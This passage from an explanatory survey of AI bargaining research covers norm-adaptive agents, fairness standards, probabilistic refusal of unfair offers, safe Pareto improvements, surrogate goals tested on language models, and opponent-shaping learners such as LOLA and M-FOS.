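LOLA isn't given a welfare function, but some of its training runs in Bach or Stravinsky still settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from different runs then failed to match. Using the same algorithm on both sides therefore doesn't ensure a shared standard. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. Stastny and colleagues labelled the runs closest to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", but these differed little from the others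 and caused little additional failure.

The amTFT(w) agents failed in different ways in the two bargaining games. In Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that always chooses Bach estimates that its opponent loses by choosing Stravinsky. The opponent's running total therefore never rises, so the agent detects no defection and doesn't punish. It keeps choosing Bach and getting nothing because it has no other cooperative policy to switch to.

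In the asymmetric Coin Game, the opponent gains by taking a Disagreement coin. If it does so to even out the payoffs, an agent trained on the sum of the payoffs still counts the gain as defection and punishes the opponent. The agent can't distinguish this opponent from a greedy one because it judges every move by a single idea of cooperation.

### Agents that accept several standards

Stastny and colleagues call a policy *norm-adaptive* if it can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. They define a norm as a specification of how to behave, what counts as a deviation and how to punish one. Their example, amTFT(W), accepts a set W of welfare functions. It starts with one, and if it detects that the opponent is following a different welfare function, it draws again from W. It punishes only when disagreement about the welfare function doesn't explain the opponent's behaviour.

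If two such agents each accept both Bach and Stravinsky and draw at random after every mismatch, each draw has an even chance of matching. They waste one round on average before they agree. They end up at each concert equally often, so their expected payoffs approach (3, 1.5), the same as under the Nash rule.

In the experiments with Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents had no welfare function in common. One flexible agent was enough, provided that its set included the other's rule. The scores in the asymmetric Coin Game, where 1 is the best possible, were less uniform:

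| First player accepts | Second player accepts only the sum | Second player accepts only the inequality-averse rule | Second player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the inequality-averse rule | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the first player became flexible and to 0.69 when the second did. But the opposite mismatch, with the inequality-averse agent in the first position, scored 0.92 without either player being flexible. This is probably because the second player gains less from the Cooperation coin. If only the second player thinks it deserves compensation, it takes coins and the first player punishes it. If the first player is the only one who thinks so, it would let the second player take those coins, but the second player never does. If this explanation is right, a difference in standards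 does the most damage in this game when each player follows the standard that favours itself.

### What flexibility costs

Suppose Row accepts both concerts and Column accepts only Stravinsky. Row keeps drawing until it reaches Stravinsky, and the game ends at (2, 2). Column may believe in the egalitarian rule, or it may have adopted the rule to get a higher payoff than the coin toss gives. Column's moves and Row's payoff are the same either way. Row's payoff of 2 is its fair share under the egalitarian rule, but 1 less than its share under the Nash rule and 2 less than its share under the utilitarian rule.

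Row could be just as stubborn. The payoffs below are long-run averages, leaving out the few rounds that flexible agents lose at the start.

| | Column accepts both | Column accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Row accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken in which being flexible corresponds to swerving. amTFT(W) makes it easier for agents to agree once they meet, but their designers still conflict over which standards to include in W. The floor does not help Row here, because every agreed outcome in the table gives Row at least 2, well above 4/3.

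An agent can also take advantage of a flexible partner without excluding anything. Suppose Row draws Bach 90% of the time while Column draws evenly. They still need only one extra round on average, but 90% of their agreements are now on Bach, so Row's average payoff is 3.8 and Column's is 1.1. If Column responds by drawing Stravinsky 90% of the time, the agreements are evenly split again, but the agents waste an average of about four and a half rounds before agreeing. Stastny and colleagues recognize that agents may also disagree about how to resolve disagreements over norms.

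People may also learn to exploit flexible agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that people may bargain more aggressively if they realize they are negotiating with a language model that concedes easily.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no algorithm can avoid the trade-off entirely. Suppose Column's strategy and Row's choice of Stravinsky form an equilibrium with payoffs (2, 2). Then, by the definition of an equilibrium, Row can't get more than 2 against that strategy. Likewise, if Row's strategy supports an equilibrium with payoffs (4, 1), Column can't get more than 1 against it. When these two strategies meet, Row therefore gets at most 2 and Column at most 1. If Column's strategy gave an insistent Row more than 2, it would cooperate more robustly, but Row would gain by insisting. An agent that always accepts Bach when Row insists on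 it is an extreme case, since it gives Row 4.

The players could reach (2, 1) by spending a third of the rounds at each concert and deliberately missing each other in the remaining third. This is much better than (0, 0), and neither player gains by insisting. Without such an arrangement, equilibrium strategies can do far worse. An agent that punishes its opponent forever after one deviation may perform perfectly with copies of itself, because they never deviate. But when it meets a similar agent with a different standard, one mismatch ends cooperation for good, and a designer who tested only in self-play would not see this problem.

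### Rejecting demands that no impartial rule supports

Stastny and colleagues propose that agents be flexible only among reasonable standards of fairness. They require a welfare function to be impartial and to select Pareto-optimal outcomes. Their example is a game with two equilibria, worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, because each player prefers a different one. They reject (1, 11), which has a lower total, a lower minimum payoff and more inequality, because no impartial welfare function would choose it.

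An impartial rule must rank (1, 11) and (11, 1) equally, because they differ only in which player gets which payoff. Both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1), so any impartial rule that ranks an outcome higher when both players do better must rank (15, 10) above (1, 11). An agent could use this test to refuse a demand for (1, 11) without deciding which impartial rule is right.

The same test rejects nothing in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. Swapping (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is worse than (2, 2) for one player and better for the other, so (4, 1) passes, as does the coin toss. Each player can justify its most selfish efficient demand, (4, 1) for Row and (2, 2) for Column, with a respectable rule, so the test doesn't stop either player from choosing the rule that gives it the highest payoff.

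Impartiality alone is also a weak requirement. A rule that ranks outcomes by the better-off player's payoff, and uses the other payoff only to break ties, treats both players alike. But in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, it would rank the exploitative split of 0.375 and 0.875 above equal cooperation at 0.75 each. Designers who want to exclude that split have to exclude the rule too, for instance by accepting only the four standard rules, and they then have to justify their list.

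The filter's result can also depend on the units of the payoffs. If the second player's payoffs are multiplied by 15, the two outcomes become (15, 150) and (1, 165), and the utilitarian rule now selects the second, with a total of 166 compared with 165. A player who exaggerates how much it cares can therefore make an unreasonable demand look reasonable. In Bach or Stravinsky, the utilitarian rule would choose Column's favourite concert if Column just reported more than twice its true payoffs. The experiments avoided this problem by assuming that every agent knows the other's true rewards, which Stastny and colleagues consider unrealistic outside a simulation.

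### Later work on agents that change their standards

Language models from different developers behave very differently in games. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed between generations, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models.

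A model's cooperation rate is a poor predictor of the share it will demand. Affonso found that when models bargained with one another, their average demands stayed between 32% and 51% of the total, regardless of how much they cooperated in other games. This doesn't show that the models share a standard of fairness, because an equal split is an obvious answer when both sides are in the same position. Games that put the two sides in different positions would be a better test of whether they share one.

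*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4, released in 2023, played Bach or Stravinsky and chose its own preferred option in every round, whereas people typically take turns. Prompting the model differently improved coordination. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) offers a richer test, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. In one small version, two players border the same neutral province, and each of the two Pareto-optimal equilibria gives it to a different player.

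In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents adapt to a community by inferring its existing rules from behaviour and then complying with them. This avoids clashes, but the paper leaves to future work the question of when an agent should follow a norm and when it should try to change it. An agent that always complied would also follow a norm that gives it very little.

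In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) let an agent choose its welfare function by trial and error. Their algorithm, WelFuSe, plays many episodes with the same opponent. It can try to maximize its own payoff, the smaller of the two payoffs or the equality of the payoffs, always assuming that the opponent will respond selfishly. It then favours whichever objective has earned it the most.

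In Chicken, two copies of WelFuSe gave up the selfish objective, settled on a mixture of the other two, and avoided the crash. Against a simple learner that only follows its own reward, WelFuSe became selfish and got the leader's outcome. It therefore treats an opponent fairly only when doing so raises its own payoff, and takes what it can from an opponent that yields. Levi and colleagues also found that none of the three objectives works in every game. In their version of Bach or Stravinsky, maximizing the smaller payoff doesn't determine which concert to attend, but in another game it does better than maximizing equality.

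A selfish agent can get a lower payoff than a fairer agent would, even against a selfish opponent. In Levi and colleagues' Tandem Game, an agent that pursues its own payoff gets −30 against another selfish agent and −6.24 against an egalitarian one. An egalitarian agent does better against both, getting −11.24 and 0 respectively, so a designer has a selfish reason to choose the fairer objective. In Chicken, the designer has no such reason when the opponent gives in.

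DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) try to limit the damage when agents keep their incompatible demands. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, they study programs that can read each other's code before they act. If the programs' default strategies would lead to a wasteful outcome and both programs accept the same improvement on it, they play the improvement instead. In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own favourite, no meeting takes place, but they can agree in advance to fall back on the third slot.

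DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. One assumption is that the other side won't punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. The players are then guaranteed at least these payoffs even if they don't agree on a standard of fairness, but they aren't guaranteed anything more.

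In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, the guaranteed payoffs would be 2 for Row and 1 for Column, the same pair that limits what two insistent equilibrium strategies can achieve. Replacing (0, 0) with (2, 1) in the table of flexible and stubborn agents makes stubbornness safer. A stubborn Row now gets 2 against a stubborn Column, as a flexible Row would, and still gets 4 against a flexible Column. Column's position is similar. If both designers therefore choose stubborn agents, the agents get (2, 1), although two flexible agents would have averaged (3, 1.5).

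## Accepting an unfair split only if the other side loses by it

Norm-adaptive agents accept whatever standard of fairness their partner holds, so a designer can gain by building an agent that holds only the standard most favourable to itself. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposes letting an agent accept less than its fair payoff, but only on terms that also leave the other side with less than it would have had under the fair outcome. An agent then gains nothing by exaggerating its claim, and two parties who honestly disagree can still keep part of the gains from cooperation.

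### A bargain below the fair point

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players are programs that can read each other's code and reach binding agreements, so knowing which round is last doesn't undermine cooperation. With the agent's payoff first, the totals are (12, 12) if both cooperate in every round and (8, 8) if both defect in every round.

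Suppose the other program offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that the agent cooperates in all four. The agent would get 9 and the other program 14. This is Pareto-optimal and better for both than no deal, but the other program takes six sevenths of the surplus. If the agent accepted, every program that could read its code would make it the same offer, so Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse.

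Suppose the other side sincerely believes that (12, 12) favours the agent and that (11, 13) is fair. (The numbers are illustrative, since in this game the other side can get at most 12.67 when the agent gets 11.) If the agent accepted (11, 13), other programs would have a reason to adopt the same belief. Accepting (10, 11) gives them no such reason, because the other side gets 11 instead of the 12 it could have had by agreeing to the agent's standard.

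The demander can accept (10, 11) on the same grounds, because it thinks the agent deserves 11 and the agent gets only 10. Both get more than the 8 each would get without a deal. They could reach these payoffs with a randomized plan that averages 2.4 rounds of mutual cooperation, 1.4 of mutual defection and 0.2 in which only the demander defects.

Yudkowsky suggests that each side list the outcomes it would accept, starting with its own fair point and getting worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). If the two lists have no outcome in common, the players make no deal.

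### Refusing some of the time

In the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, the responder can't make a counteroffer like (10, 11). Yudkowsky later proposed that the responder refuse unfair offers with some probability. *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates his solution for a pot of 10, with 5 each as the fair split. If the proposer claims 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would do better by offering an equal split. For larger claims, the responder makes the proposer's expected payoff a little lower still.

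| Proposer claims | Responder accepts with probability | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average loss from the pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | just under 0.83 | just under 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | just under 0.71 | just under 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 9 | just under 0.56 | just under 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

A responder who rejected every offer below 5 would also deter unfair claims, but it would get nothing whenever a proposer made one anyway. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends Yudkowsky's rule from offers to threats. A reader of that post suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the fraction offered. That would also make an equal split the proposer's best offer, but the responder would accept it only half the time. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder accepts each offer as often as it can without rewarding unfair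 claims.

Suppose a proposer would get F from a fair split and d after a refusal, but claims x. It will average less than F if the responder accepts with a probability below (F − d)/(x − d). In the four-round prisoner's dilemma, F is 12, d is 8 and x is 14, so the responder could accept (9, 14) just under two thirds of the time. The responder would then average about 8.67, compared with 8 if it always refused. Unbending strategies likewise make an extortioner's score fall as its demand rises.

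*Probabilistic Negotiation* also describes an attempt to use the idea at work. An employee of a financial technology company told their manager how likely they were to stay after each possible performance rating: 100% after the best rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager didn't see the roll, so an employee who wanted to keep the job could have ignored a bad one. The stated probabilities could therefore influence the manager only if the manager trusted the employee to follow them.

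### Ways around the penalty

All of this assumes that the agent already knows the fair point. Yudkowsky acknowledges the assumption and leaves open how to find the point.

The penalty must also account for the demander's alternatives. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller accepts an unfairly low price for paperclips but sells only half as many. If a shop next door makes the same offer, the buyer can get the other half there and loses nothing.

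Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game can get 2 elsewhere if the responder refuses. If the responder accepted a claim of 6 five times out of six, the proposer would average 5.33, more than its fair 5. For the proposer to lose by claiming 6, the responder would have to accept less than three quarters of the time. But the outside option may also change the fair split. With disagreement values of 2 and 0, the Nash rule gives the proposer 6, so by that rule the responder would be punishing a fair claim.

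A proposer who can make a second offer can also get around the rule. Suppose the responder, after one refusal, will consider only offers of at least 5. The proposer can then start by claiming 9 and offer an equal split if the responder refuses, a tactic described in the discussion of Samin's post. The first claim succeeds about 5/9 of the time, so the proposer averages 7.2 and the responder 2.8. The responder could reject every first offer, explain its rule and treat the next offer as final. But the proposer may have an honest reason to improve its offer, perhaps because its alternative turned out worse than expected. A responder who can't tell this from a tactic will miss some good deals.

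The rule also doesn't help against a proposer who committed to claiming 9 before hearing about the rule. The responder then gets 0.56 on average, but could have had 1 by accepting. The same problem arises in Chicken, where each side wants to commit first. A threatener has as much reason to ignore its target's policy as the target has to ignore the threat.

Random refusal also requires the responder to know what the other side has claimed. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (2022) studies responders who observe claims imperfectly. Conflict then sometimes occurs even though both players know each other's preferences, and the risk rises as observation becomes less precise. If the players meet repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims when both see the same signal of the claim, but deterrence may be impossible when only the responder sees it.

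### How large the penalty should be

When honest parties disagree, both apply the penalty and both lose. Suppose Row thinks a pot of 10 should be split 5:5, while Column thinks Row should get 4 and Column 6. For each unit by which a player falls short of its own fair payoff, it requires the other to fall short by at least k units of what the player thinks the other deserves. In Yudkowsky's list of outcomes, k is 1/2. If r and c are the payoffs of Row and Column, the two conditions are

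5 − c ≥ k(5 − r) and 4 − r ≥ k(6 − c).

The best outcome that satisfies both gives Column (5 − 6k)/(1 − k) and Row 1 less than that.

| Penalty k | Row | Column | Loss from the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, proposed a rule that amounts to setting k at 0, so that each player gets what the other thinks is fair for that player. In the four-round prisoner's dilemma, the standards (12, 12) and (11, 13) would lead to (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, Row's (4, 1) and Column's (2, 2) would lead to (2, 1), the same payoffs that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's method of renegotiation guarantees. Armstrong argues that players can't do better if neither may get more than the other thinks is fair.

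Under Armstrong's rule, a player's standard affects only the other player's payoff, so a player can't gain by exaggerating its claim but also has no incentive to be fair. Column gets 5 whether it says that Row deserves 5, 4 or nothing. A critic in the same discussion imagines "pirates", agents who choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is unaffected. A little malice or random error could do the same harm. Even a small penalty solves this problem. At k = 0.1, Column gets 5 if it adopts Row's standard and 4.89 if it keeps its own.

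Column could also threaten to lower its estimate of what Row deserves, and would lose nothing by doing so. Armstrong accepts that his rule leaves room for blackmail but argues that every system does.

Another reason for a penalty is that some agents may give in. Suppose a share s of the Row players accepts Column's claim of 6, while the others apply the penalty. In this example, Column gains by claiming 6 whenever s is greater than k. With no penalty, Column gains by exaggerating if even one Row player gives in. If k is 1/2, more than half of them would have to give in, but each honest disagreement would waste 3 of the 10 units.

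The right penalty depends on how common exploiters, honest dissenters and pushovers are. Critics of Samin's post suspect that in real disputes, which involve many issues at once, random refusal might waste nearly as much as never giving in. People could reduce the waste by adjusting their idea of fairness when others keep rejecting their offers, but an exploiter could then reject offers to change that idea.

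### Fair sets that always overlap

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) turns Yudkowsky's proposal into a procedure for any number of players. An outcome is a strategy for each player, possibly randomized. Each player has a *fair set* of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, though it may still be happy to exploit others. The procedure keeps only the outcomes that are in every player's fair set and chooses a Pareto-optimal one from among them.

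The procedure would fail if the fair sets had nothing in common, so Garrabrant places three conditions on them. Whatever the others do, each player must have at least one acceptable response, meaning one that it considers unexploited. Any mixture of acceptable responses must also be acceptable. The third condition is continuity. If a sequence of outcomes approaches a limit, and acceptable responses to those outcomes also approach a limit, then the limiting response must be acceptable for the limiting outcome.

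For each outcome, the players' acceptable responses together determine a set of outcomes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some outcome belongs to its own set. In that outcome, every player uses a response it considers unexploited, so the outcome lies in all the fair sets.

Garrabrant gives three examples based on a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, the first gets 2q − p and the second gets 2p − q.

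Suppose each player feels exploited whenever the other gets more. The first player's fair set requires p ≤ q and the second's requires p ≥ q, so only outcomes with p = q are in both sets. The best of these is full cooperation, which gives each player 1.

In another example, each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, for payoffs of 1.1 to itself and 0.8 to the other. Each player caps the other's payoff at 0.8 and lowers that cap by 0.1 for each unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept has each cooperating with probability 23/30, for a payoff of about 0.77 each. Armstrong's rule would give them 0.8 each, so most of the loss comes from the players' incompatible standards and little from the penalty.

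In the remaining example, one player considers itself exploited when its opponent gets more than it does. The opponent is an unconditional cooperator, which considers an outcome fair whenever it cooperates itself. Both fair sets contain every outcome with q = 1. The first player gets 2 − p and the cooperator gets 2p − 1, so the payoffs range from (1, 1) to (2, −1). All these outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and the procedure doesn't determine which one the players get. At (2, −1), the cooperator gets less than its floor of 0, but it doesn't count this as exploitation, so the procedure can't protect it.

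### A candidate for the fair point

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, from 2022, is an attempt to derive a fair point from the game itself. The two-player version assumes that the players can pay each other and measure their payoffs in the same currency.

1. A random draw gives one player the initiative. It commits to a strategy and pays the other just enough to respond in the way that maximizes their total payoff.
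2. The other player proposes the best outcome overall. It guarantees the first player the payoff from step 1 and keeps the rest.
3. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two possible draws.

We can apply the published formula to the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game if we treat its payoffs as money. If Row has the initiative, it commits to Bach and gets 4, which leaves 1 for Column. If Column has the initiative, it commits to Stravinsky, which would give each player 2. Row then proposes Bach instead, where the total is 5, and pays Column 1 so that Column still has 2 and Row keeps 3. Averaging the two cases gives Row 3.5 and Column 1.5, so they should both choose Bach and Row should pay Column 0.5.

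The ROSE value's main advantage is that it resists some threats. Suppose Column gets a device that can destroy 3 units of Row's payoff, whatever the players choose, without reducing its own payoff. Under an earlier solution, the CoCo value, Column could use the device to demand a larger share. Under ROSE, the device wouldn't help Column, because Column can extract only the difference between the total payoff and the best payoff Row could get on its own, and using the device would lower both by 3 units.

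Column can still increase its share by using a device that harms Row only if Row insists on a large payoff. But Column's gain depends on the most it could win for itself, so making the threat more destructive doesn't keep increasing the gain.

This resistance to threats can have strange results for sellers. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to one customer or throw it away. The baker should get one cent, because throwing the bread away would bring in nothing. If they agree on the price before the baker bakes the loaf, and the ingredients cost $1, the baker gets $1.01. Many people would say the baker deserves more of the surplus.

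In bargaining problems without payments, a game may have several ROSE points, and the players would have to bargain over which to use. They may also disagree about whether to use ROSE at all. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, an egalitarian Column could ask for 2.5, half of the total of 5, instead of 1.5.

### Making failed bargains less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how agents bargain so that all of them are better off whatever their original strategies were. The two scheduling assistants who agree to fall back on a third meeting slot are an example. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, argues that such changes can make conflict less costly without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization.)

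DiGiovanni's agenda describes two AI systems that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement would reduce the damage when these demands clash, but DiGiovanni warns that AI systems or their overseers might make commitments that rule out such improvements. A companion guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), discusses how to test models for this.

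Finding a safe Pareto improvement can also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only afterwards. They find efficient methods for some cases but prove that in others, deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally hard.

If both players lose less when the responder refuses, refusals also penalize unfair claims less. Suppose both players in the ultimatum game got 2 after a refusal instead of nothing. The fair split would still be 5:5, but the responder would have to refuse a claim of 6 about a quarter of the time, instead of about a sixth, to keep the proposer's average just under 5. The responder's average would rise from 3.33 to 3.5.

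*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to succeed and costs her the same to carry out, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob isn't harmed.

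Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $200, leaving the market would cost him $50, and his agent gives in 40% of the time. Without the surrogate goal, Bob's expected loss is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 200 = $140. With it, his expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = $20. In both cases, Alice has a 40% chance of getting the market and a 60% chance of losing $100.

Alice must believe the agent treats the two threats alike. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but this would change how the agent treats people who don't know about the surrogate goal.

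Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. Ideally, a model would give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

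They compared three main methods:

- **Prompting:** The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training adjusts the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three separate steps:** The model first checks for a surrogate threat, then translates it into an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation in a new context that doesn't mention the surrogate goal.

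Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step method did almost as well, and prompting did much worse. To check for side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues tested all three on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. Prompting changed it by just over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't.

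The tests used models now several generations old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, which left usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models tended never to give in to threats, so the experimenters also wrote prompts that made the models' responses more varied. No threatening agent took part, so the results don't show whether a real opponent would trust the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

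Even if Alice switched from threatening Bob with advertisements to burning money, Bob would still lose $20 on average because his agent sometimes gives in. Refusing would then cost him nothing, so he would prefer his agent to refuse every time. But if it did, Alice would go back to the advertisements. The agent therefore has to give in to the harmless threat as often as it did to the original one, and Alice gets the market just as often as before.

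## Agents that learn to extort each other

Press and Dyson's extortioner uses probabilities calculated in advance, and Yudkowsky's responder follows a rule its designer chose. An agent can also learn to extort, or to resist extortion, through training. To do so, it has to take into account that its opponent is learning too. Researchers use the term *opponent shaping* for behaving in ways that change what an opponent learns and profiting from the change later.

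### One step ahead of the opponent

A *naive learner* adjusts its strategy in whatever direction currently raises its own payoff, treating the other player's strategy as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) paired two such learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 0 and a lone cooperator got −3. The learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 each.

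The alternative that the paper introduced is LOLA, the method that Stastny and colleagues later used in their bargaining games. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two players' strategies, V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ the derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. A naive opponent is about to change θ₂ by η∇₂V₂, where η is its step size. LOLA tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂), the agent's payoff after that change, instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). For small steps, the agent then changes θ₁ by

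δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where δ is its own step size. The first term is what a naive learner would do. In the second, ∇₂V₁ is the effect of the opponent's strategy on the agent's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is the effect of the agent's strategy on the direction in which the opponent learns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent benefits when the opponent cooperates more, so the second term favours strategies that make cooperation pay for the opponent. Two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit for tat and averaged −1.06.

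A LOLA agent exploits a naive learner. When the two played each other, LOLA averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. The floor is −2, so LOLA took about 61% of the surplus, which all four fairness rules would split equally. The naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner. LOLA scored higher, −1.04, against a second LOLA agent in the same set of tests, so it gained less by exploiting the weaker learner than by cooperating with an equal.

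Foerster and colleagues also tried to exploit LOLA with an agent built on the assumption that its opponent uses LOLA. That agent averaged −1.17 and LOLA averaged −1.14, so the attempt left both worse off. The researchers didn't test opponents that search through all strategies instead of improving by small steps.

LOLA has two practical weaknesses. It needs access to the opponent's parameters or must estimate them from behaviour. In the Coin Game, agents with full access picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with only about 60% for agents that had to estimate. LOLA also assumes a naive opponent, which is false whenever the opponent is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without being shaped in return.

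### Treating the opponent's learning as part of the game

Later methods avoid calculating the opponent's next learning step. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS) treats a series of games as one long game. The opponent updates its strategy between games, and M-FOS learns from experience which behaviour earns the highest total over the series. It needs no formula for how the opponent learns, but it has to play many series against the same opponent, which is reset to its untrained state before each one.

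*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) compared these methods using the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments. The last column is calculated from the scores, with −2 as the floor.

| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average | First player's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 | 59% |
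| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.65 | −1.88 | 92% |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −1.02 | −1.02 | 50% |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | 50% |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS gained about eleven times as much above the floor as its opponent did. When both agents could shape their opponents, they split the surplus equally and wasted almost none of it.

### How two extortioners came to cooperate

In M-FOS, one agent learns quickly and the other learns slowly how to influence it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) at Google gave every agent both roles in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Each agent was a small neural network that read the full history of a game before each move, so it could adapt to its opponent during the game while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed the same. Training changed the weights between games.

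The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player therefore gets 1 per round when both cooperate, and can guarantee itself at least 0 by defecting. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they had.

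Agents trained in this mixture ended up cooperating with each other. This happened with a standard reinforcement learning method and with a new one, in which the agent simulates the next 15 rounds before choosing a move. The results are averages over ten runs with different random starting conditions.

Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection:

- **Removing the fixed strategies:** The agents met only another learner, so they had no reason to work out what kind of opponent they were facing.
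- **Identifying the opponent:** Before each game, the agents received the exact probabilities of a fixed opponent, or a signal that the opponent was a learner. They no longer had to infer anything from its behaviour.

Weis and colleagues repeated the process in stages to find out why the original mixture produced cooperation. They first trained an agent against fixed strategies only. It learned to recognize each one within a game and switch to the best response. They then froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by rewarding it just enough to make it cooperate. Finally, they trained two of these extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative, within each game and from one game to the next.

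The last stage is surprising because two of Press and Dyson's extortioners end up defecting against each other. Unlike them, the trained extortioners could still change their strategies. Each made cooperation more profitable for the other, and each responded to that incentive. Neither could keep the larger share, because that requires a partner that adapts without making demands of its own.

The outcome was less stable with the standard training method than with the other. Pairs of extortioners trained with the standard method first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

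### When only one side can extort

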